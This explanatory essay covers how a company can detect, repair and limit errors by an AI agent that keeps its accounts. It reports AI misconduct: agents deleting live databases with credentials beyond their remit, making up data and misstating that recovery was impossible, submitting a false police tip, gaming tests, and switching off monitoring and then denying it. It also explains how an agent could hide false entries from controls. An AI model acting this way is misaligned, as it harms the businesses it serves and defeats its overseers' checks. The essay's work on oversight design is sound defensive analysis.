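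Selective repair starts at T1 and follows the arrows, undoing T1, T2, T4 and T5 but keeping T3. It then reruns T2 at the correct rate, which gives a cost of £800, and reruns T4, which leaves £1,200. When it reruns T5, the purchasing tool rejects the £1,220 order.

Replaying also shows which affected transactions did no harm. If the printer had cost £900, the order would have gone through with either budget figure and would not need correcting.

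Brown and Patterson built a version of this for email in *Undo for Operators* (2003). Their system returned the mail store to a point before a mistake, let the operator fix the cause, and then replayed what users had done since. Warp, which Chandra, Kim and colleagues described in 2011, did something similar for websites. It recorded page requests and database queries so that it could rerun the ones an attack or mistake had affected. If a user's action no longer made sense after the repair, Warp asked the user what to do.

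### Tracing and replaying an agent's work

Tracing an error's spread requires a record of what each transaction read, but ordinary database logs mainly record what it wrote. Reads are easier to record for agents than for clerks, because an agent gets its information through tool calls, which the company can save, while nobody can log everything a clerk noticed on a screen.

However, agents read so much that tracing may flag far too many records. Suppose each task reads 20 records and writes one new one. On average, 20 later tasks will read each record, so one bad record leads to 20 suspect records, 400 more at the next step and 8,000 at the one after. Most of those tasks would have written the same thing with the correct data, but the company can't know that until it has checked or replayed them.

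Replaying an agent's decision is also less reliable than replaying a calculation. A program will always convert $1,000 at £0.80 to the dollar into £800, but an agent that repeats the printer order may choose a different printer for reasons unrelated to the budget. It therefore seems better for programs to redo the calculations and for people to get a short list of the decisions that depended on the results. In the example, the system could correct the rate, the cost and the budget automatically, and ask the department what to do about the printer.

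Tracing is useful even if the company repairs everything by hand. As soon as someone finds the wrong rate, the company can trace which payments and orders depend on it and hold them back. Otherwise the agent would keep using the bad data while people worked out how to correct it.

### Where repair ends

Undoing T5 removes the order from the company's database, but the supplier may already have shipped the printer. The company would have to return it, perhaps for a fee, or make up the missing £20. If the mistake had sent money to a thief, the company might not get it back. A hospital can correct a wrong dose in a patient's chart, but if a nurse has already given the drug, the patient needs treatment.

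Decisions are harder to trace than payments. A bank may have lent the company money after reading a profit figure that was too high because of the van repair error. The bank's decision isn't a transaction in the company's ledger, so it can't be traced there. A land registry likewise can't track what people do after reading its records.

The company can at least log who opened or received a report and tell them about the correction. This is slow and sometimes embarrassing, and it won't reach someone who heard the figure in a meeting.

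### PocketOS and its backups

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports founder Jeremy Crane's account of what happened there in April 2026. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the firm's test environment when its credentials failed to match. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, a kind of virtual disk. This deleted the live database in about nine seconds, along with the volume's backups. PocketOS appeared to have lost three months of reservations.

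The agent had found an access token on the user's machine. In a statement quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, Crane wrote that the firm had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the version of events from Railway, which hosted the database. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. A customer who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command directly did not.

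Crane said that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data, so they were deleted too. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Railway restored everything within 30 minutes of its chief executive hearing about the problem, so most of the 30 hours of disruption Crane described passed before the firm reached someone who had access to a surviving copy.

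Those disaster backups don't cover every kind of loss. In a later support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked Railway to recover a business's bookings, customer data and financial records after a command destroyed the database's tables. The answer was that Railway could recover a deleted volume, but this volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command, which Railway could not reverse without backups the customer had set up. An agent's wrong entries cause the same kind of loss, because they are also made by valid commands in a working database.

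### The false tip in Philadelphia

PocketOS found out about its data loss almost at once because rental companies couldn't operate without the data, whereas a false entry doesn't interrupt business in this way.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), one page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form with a claim that it might have information about a case.

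The police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, a date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report it. The notification came 81 days after the tip, but the dates don't show how much of that time passed before Anthropic found the tip.

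Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems fair, because the site never forwarded the tip to the police. But the tip didn't reach detectives because it was marked as spam, not because of any check on the agent. Detectives are supposed to verify a tip before treating it as fact, but if one had copied this tip into a case file, later readers might have had less reason to doubt it.

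Another case took even longer to find, about seven months. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test that was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts of such tests missed the incident because it left out some of the tests with internet access. Anthropic found the incident in August.

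Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. It first scanned for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. It found no other cases as serious. The transcripts had existed all along, so better logging alone would not have shortened the delay. A company that saves everything its agent does still has to search those records regularly and make sure the search covers every place where the agent can act.

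### Backups out of the agent's reach

The invented company should keep its backups under a separate account whose credentials are not on any machine the agent can use. PocketOS didn't intend to give its agent permission to delete data, but the agent found a token that allowed it. Narrower tokens would have helped, but it is safer to assume that an agent may find any credential it can reach.

The company also has to keep backups for longer than its errors go unnoticed. If it deletes each backup after 30 days and finds an error after 45, every remaining copy contains the error. Keeping every nightly copy for a year could be expensive, but one copy a month for 13 months would cover the period between annual audits. Someone should also practise restoring the backups, to check before they are needed that they protect the tables as well as the disk.

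### Limits on how fast an agent can write

The agent makes about four entries a minute, so a limit of ten a minute would leave it room for busy periods. If the agent gets stuck in a loop and someone notices after half an hour, it will have made at most 300 bad entries. Without a limit, an agent making 20 entries a second would have made 36,000.

Different operations need different limits. If the company normally changes two suppliers' bank details a day, ten changes in an hour should stop the agent even though ten invoices in a minute are fine. A limit on the total value of payments would help for the same reason.

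Rate limits can't stop a single disastrous command, and the agent deleted PocketOS's database with just one. The company should remove such commands from the agent's tools or have the system delay them. Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to deletions by programs and now delays the deletion of the backups as well.

### Waiting periods before payment

A delay between posting an invoice and paying it gives the company time to catch errors while it can still repair them. Many invoices aren't due for 30 days, so waiting may cost nothing. After a supplier's bank details change, the company could wait five days before the next payment and notify the supplier at the phone number or address already on file. A supplier who didn't ask for the change then has time to object.

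The wait only helps if someone is likely to find the error during it. Suppose an error has the same chance of discovery every day. Then:

share found before payment = 1 − e^(−waiting period / average detection delay)

If errors take an average of 15 days to detect, only 28% are found during a five-day wait before payment. If a nightly check cuts that average to one day, 99% are found during the same wait. Lengthening the wait without improving the checks mostly delays payments to suppliers.

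Hospitals often can't wait for an audit to find errors, so they have to check an order before it takes effect. A pharmacist's review of the riskiest orders is more useful than a later audit.

### Checks that keep up with the agent

Monthly checks date from when people wrote the entries. A clerk who posts 100 entries a day posts 2,000 in a month of 20 working days. The agent posts that many in one day, so the company would have to check every day to have no more unchecked entries than before. It might be simpler to schedule checks by volume, for example after every 2,000 entries, so that they become more frequent if the agent speeds up.

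The company could check more often without more work by spreading its monthly sample of 598 entries across the month, at about 30 a day, instead of checking them all at the end. The daily samples would find about the same number of errors, but sooner. Suppose a change of invoice layout makes the agent get 5% of its entries wrong. A random sample of 30 has a 79% chance of including at least one wrong entry on the first day. If the change comes early in the month and the company waits for the month-end sample, the agent will have posted nearly 2,000 wrong entries by then.

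Running a check more often finds errors sooner only if the check can detect them. A nightly comparison with the bank statement finds duplicate payments sooner, but it will never catch the misposted van repair. Someone has to read the garage's job sheets more often to find that error sooner.

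## Errors the agent hides

Reading more of the garage's job sheets uncovers more misposted repairs because the agent's mistakes don't depend on which sheets somebody will read. A hidden error may depend on what somebody will read, because the agent has acted to stop anyone finding it. In error 6, the agent invented £410 of bank charges because a check was about to reveal a difference of £410.

Detection rates measured on honest mistakes are a poor guide to how often errors the agent hides will be caught. If the company only samples invoices above £1,000, and the agent has learned this, it can keep its false entries below £1,000, and no sample, however large, will include one. Extra approvers also help less than they do with honest mistakes, because a false document that satisfies one of them will probably satisfy the others.

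### Histories that look the same

Chen and colleagues, who built the staging system Cordon, put the problem in a general form. Call everything that happens during a task its history. A control works from only part of the history, which we can call its view. Suppose that a good history G and a bad history B give a control the same view:

view(G) = view(B)

If a control has the same information about a false entry as about a genuine one, it must either pass both or stop both. Deciding at random doesn't help, because both entries then have the same chance of being stopped. An approver who rejected 90% of invented bank charges would also reject 90% of the genuine charges that looked like them, and a cleverer approver with the same information would do no better.

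An agent that is hiding an error can keep adjusting the entry until the visible records look the same as they would under a correct history, whereas an honest mistake would look that way only by accident.

An agent's ability to hide errors limits all four safeguards. A database checks entries against its rules, but invented charges can pass because their debits and credits are equal, as they would be for real charges. Under separation of duties, the approver relies on what the screen shows, so an agent that writes the summary and picks the attachments can make a false case look true. Reconciling totals gives the same result whether the entries are right or the agent has made up the missing amount. An immutable log preserves a false reason as securely as a true one, and it has no record of what the agent does outside the logged tools.

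A better control requires the approver to check evidence that would differ if the charge were invented. The bank's own statement lists a genuine charge but not an invented one, so an approver who has to find the charge there can tell which it is.

Sometimes a company has the information it needs to detect a hidden error but has divided it between controls. Suppose an agent changes supplier 88's bank details, makes a payment, and then changes the details back. The person who reviews supplier records sees a change and a correction, as if someone had fixed a typing mistake. The person who reviews payments sees a payment to an approved supplier. Someone who combined the two lists in date order would see that the payment fell between the changes, a sequence that is unlikely to be innocent.

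### How people hide false entries

Employee fraud is the best-measured comparison. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE, 2026), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, as reported by ACFE members who investigated them. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection. Only 11% of the cases involved no concealment. In 19%, the fraudster created false transactions in the accounting system, and in 7% they forced or altered a reconciliation, much as in error 6.

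Tips exposed 43% of the frauds and internal audits 15%. Account reconciliation exposed only 5%, and external audits no more than 3%. Reconciliation may still deter many frauds, and those it exposed had lasted a median of eight months, compared with 18 for those that external auditors found. But an employee who steals from a company that reconciles its accounts will presumably choose a method that reconciliation won't catch. The survey leaves out frauds that nobody has found, so the typical fraud may well last longer than 12 months.

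Tips expose many frauds, but they are less likely to expose an AI agent's errors. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, exposing roughly a quarter of all the frauds. According to ACFE, 84% of fraudsters showed at least one behavioural warning sign, but an agent has no lifestyle or mood for colleagues to notice. Customers and suppliers, who gave almost a third of the tips, can still complain about an agent's entries. They have little reason to do so unless an error costs them money, and the invented bank charges cost them nothing.

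### Société Générale's missed alerts

In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale announced a loss of €4.9 billion from the hidden trades of one employee, Jérôme Kerviel. Kerviel was supposed to buy one investment and sell a very similar one, so that a fall in the market would hardly matter. Instead he bet on which way the market would move, and entered fictitious trades in the opposite direction to make his bets look balanced. He started with small amounts in 2005, and by 18 January 2008 his real position was €49 billion.

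Société Générale limited the net position of Kerviel's desk, what remained after offsetting trades, to a market risk of €125 million. *Mission Green* (2008), the final report of the bank's internal inspectors, found that his manager checked this limit satisfactorily. The check couldn't reveal the fraud because a real trade offset by a fictitious one gave the same net figure as two real trades.

Asking the other party to a fictitious trade would have exposed it at once. Kerviel had worked in the department that checked trades, and knew the procedures. He used trades that the bank wouldn't confirm until shortly before a distant settlement date, or trades with another company in the group, which it didn't confirm at all. He cancelled them before anyone checked. The inspectors found 947 fictitious trades that offset his positions, and seven emails he had forged to support his explanations.

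The inspectors counted 74 alerts that the bank's checks still produced about Kerviel's trades, of which 39 were directly linked to the fraud and 25 indirectly. One alert concerned a trade due to mature on a Saturday. Typically, staff asked Kerviel for an explanation, he cancelled or changed the trade, and the anomaly disappeared.

In *SG moves on from Kerviel*, a bank executive named Mustier explains that different parts of the back office handled different products. Each time Kerviel agreed to cancel a trade, he replaced it with one in a product that another part controlled. Each cancelled trade looked like a slip on its own, and nobody had a list showing that there were dozens from one trader.

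The official accounts disagree about how well each control worked by itself. Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008) says that staff generally followed the procedures but didn't systematically check any further. The French banking regulator's decision, in the *Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire* (2008), was harsher. It found serious failures by Kerviel's managers, who did not follow his activity daily or make him take his holidays as the rules required. It also found that control staff gave priority to clearing anomalies, and that the bank had no tool for detecting when one trader had many of them. The regulator reprimanded the bank and fined it €4 million. Several managers had enough information to ask harder questions even though the alerts weren't linked, so the missing link was only part of the problem.

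Kerviel was exposed because the accounting department had a copy of the data that he couldn't change. In early January 2008, he replaced the group company named in eight fictitious trades with an outside firm. This triggered an alert on 7 January. He cancelled the trades two days later, and the staff who had raised the alert closed the matter. But the accounting department had received its copy on 8 January, when the trades were still in the data. When it used that copy to calculate how much capital the bank needed, the result was far too high. The bank then contacted the firm that Kerviel had named and, according to the French finance minister's *Rapport au Premier ministre* (2008), learned that many of the trades were fictitious.

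The invented company could keep a single list of every alert about its agent, from the ledger, the bank and the supplier file. The list should include alerts that went away when the agent changed or cancelled an entry. Someone should close an alert only after finding out why the entry was there.

### Error, gaming and deceit in AI agents

Nobody disputes that Kerviel meant to deceive, but an AI agent's false entry may instead come from an error or from gaming a check. An agent makes an error when it gets something wrong without aiming to. It games a check when it does whatever passes the check instead of the work the check is meant to test, as models did when they forced matches in AccountingBench. It intends to deceive only if it acts to make somebody believe something false.

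The evidence that agents game checks is strong. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI describe a model they were training to write programs. It learned to pass the tests without doing the work and often stated this plan in its written reasoning.

This is a serious problem for separation of duties. Among the human frauds in ACFE's survey, the median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator and $324,000 with three or more. People usually have to agree to collude, but two agents with similar training could take the same shortcut without any agreement. The checker might also copy the shortcut from the maker's accepted work, so it seems safer to keep the checker from reading a stream of that work.

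Agents can also stop mentioning what they do. When Baker and colleagues penalised the model for reasoning that showed it intended to cheat, it learned to leave the intention out but still often cheated. Training can evidently cause this even if the model has no plan to mislead. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would still have thought too well of it.

The evidence of intent is harder to interpret. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was using it to build an app. By Lemkin's account, the agent had also made up data, and it told him a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked. The agent may have guessed wrongly about Replit's backups rather than lied, but either way, Lemkin would have given up data he could still recover if he had believed it. The made-up data look more like gaming,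 since they can make an unfinished program appear to work.

Tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, come closer to showing concealment. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues gave OpenAI's model o1 a goal and let it discover a monitoring system that stood in its way. In some runs o1 switched the monitoring off, and it usually denied this when the researchers questioned it afterwards. The researchers had designed the situation to tempt o1, which is now an old model. Its false denials could mean that it wanted to deceive them, but also that it had lost track of its own actions or was producing the answer that seemed most acceptable.

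There is clear evidence of gaming and false statements, and intent to deceive is a real possibility in a few cases. The difference doesn't matter for a control that has the same information either way, but it matters more when the company adds another check. An agent that games a bank reconciliation may stop once the totals agree, so a check it wasn't trying to pass has a fair chance of finding the false entry. An agent that intended to deceive would prepare for that check too.

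### Outside evidence and confirmation

The most useful evidence is evidence the agent can't write or choose. The invented company can download the bank statement through a login the agent can't use, and keep a nightly copy of the ledger somewhere the agent can't reach. Comparing successive copies would show entries that appeared and then vanished, as Kerviel's trades did.

Once a month, the company could also ask some of its suppliers to list the invoices they have sent and the payments they have received. It should use contact details it obtained before the agent had access to the supplier file, and the replies should go to someone other than the agent. This check would reveal a payment that went to a thief instead of the supplier, or a bill the agent never entered.

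Confirmation also misses some errors. A supplier knows what it received but not whether the company booked a van repair as equipment. Some suppliers won't answer, and one that was paid twice may choose not to report it. A supplier may also use an AI agent to reply, and if that agent copies the figures in the request, the reply is not independent evidence. The request should therefore ask for the supplier's figures without giving the company's own.

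### Random audits and rotation

Random audits make the agent's choice of entry matter less. The company commits the day's entries and only then draws the sample, using random numbers that the agent can't predict. If every entry has the same chance q of an audit, the chance of catching at least one of k false entries is:

1 − (1 − q)^k

If the company audits a random 100 of its 2,000 daily entries (q = 5%), it has a 5% chance of finding a single false entry. The chance of finding at least one is 51% if there are 14 false entries and 95% if there are 60. Random audits are therefore likely to expose an agent only if it makes false entries repeatedly.

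The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every false entry in the sample. An auditor who reads only the agent's summary sees only what the approver saw, so the auditor has to check each sampled entry against the bank statement, the job sheet or the supplier. That takes longer, and a company with one auditor may have to accept a much lower q.

The evidence on surprise audits for fraud committed by people is encouraging. According to ACFE, frauds lasted a median of eight months at organisations that used surprise audits and 16 months at those that didn't. Only 44% of the organisations used them. These figures don't prove that the audits caused the difference, because organisations that use them are probably careful in other ways too.

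Rotation works by interrupting the upkeep that a hidden error may need. Kerviel had to keep replacing his fictitious trades, which would have been difficult while on holiday. His reluctance to take holidays came up four times, but nobody acted on it. In the survey, frauds lasted eight months where organisations rotated jobs or required holidays, and 12 months where they didn't. ACFE also lists refusing to take holidays among the warning signs with the highest median losses, at $250,000.

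A company can suspend an agent's access for a week, as it might for an employee on holiday, and have a person or a different model do the work. The replacement shouldn't receive the agent's notes, which could present a false explanation as fact. Another copy of the same model would be a much less effective replacement because it is likely to share the agent's blind spots and may take the same shortcut. Rotation also won't expose an invented charge that needs no further attention after the month's books close.

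### Limiting the loss from an undetected entry

Since a single false entry will usually escape a random audit, the company should limit how much that entry can cost. Suppose the agent can pay at most £500 without separate approval, and the company audits 5% of those payments. If audits happened immediately, the first false payment to be caught would on average be the twentieth, so:

average false payments before discovery = cap / audit rate = £500 / 0.05 = £10,000

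That is only an average, and there is about a 5% chance that the first 58 false payments all escape detection, which would cost £29,000. Still, the calculation depends only on the cap holding and the auditor having evidence that the agent can't alter, not on the agent's error rate, its motives or how convincing its explanations are.

This estimate does not hold if the audit happens overnight, because an agent that makes 2,000 payments of £500 in a day can send £1 million before anyone draws the sample. The company therefore also needs a limit on the total amount the agent can pay each day. With a limit of £20,000, the agent could make 40 such payments, and that night's audit would have an 87% chance of including at least one of them.

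Caps are harder to set where the harm isn't financial. A hospital can't cap the harm from a missing penicillin allergy record at £500, and somebody could lose their house because of one false transfer in a land register. Even in accounts payable, changing a supplier's bank details moves no money at the time but can misdirect large sums later, so the cap has to cover the payments that follow.

### Whether such an agent should have access at all

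One view is that caps and outside evidence are enough for a bounded task. Companies have long trusted cashiers whose honesty they couldn't verify, because the till holds a limited amount and somebody else counts it. A company can treat an agent that pays small invoices from known suppliers the same way. It doesn't have to settle whether the agent is mistaken, gaming a check or lying, because it has decided in advance how much it can afford to lose. It can still keep most of the savings from automation.

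The opposing view is that a capable, persistent agent shouldn't hold such access, because the limits are only software and records. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had found a token whose owners didn't know it could do that, and in Apollo Research's tests o1 sometimes switched off its own monitoring. An agent can keep trying small variations, and a single gap is enough to get past the limits. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Cordon's guarantees cover only operations that pass through it and whose effects it can observe. The estimate of a £10,000 loss can't be relied on if the agent can act outside Cordon.

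The disagreement is largely about whether the company can keep the agent away from its own controls. This seems achievable for small invoices, because the bank can enforce the payment limit, the supplier has its own record, and an auditor can draw the sample on a machine the agent has never had access to. The first view looks right in these cases, as long as somebody tests those safeguards.

The second view is more convincing when the agent's job includes administering the database, permissions or logs, because that access lets it change the information the controls rely on. It is also more convincing for records that have no independent counterpart, or where one false entry could cause irreversible harm. In those cases, the agent can still prepare a draft, but a person who has checked the original evidence should make the entry, using a login the agent can't access.
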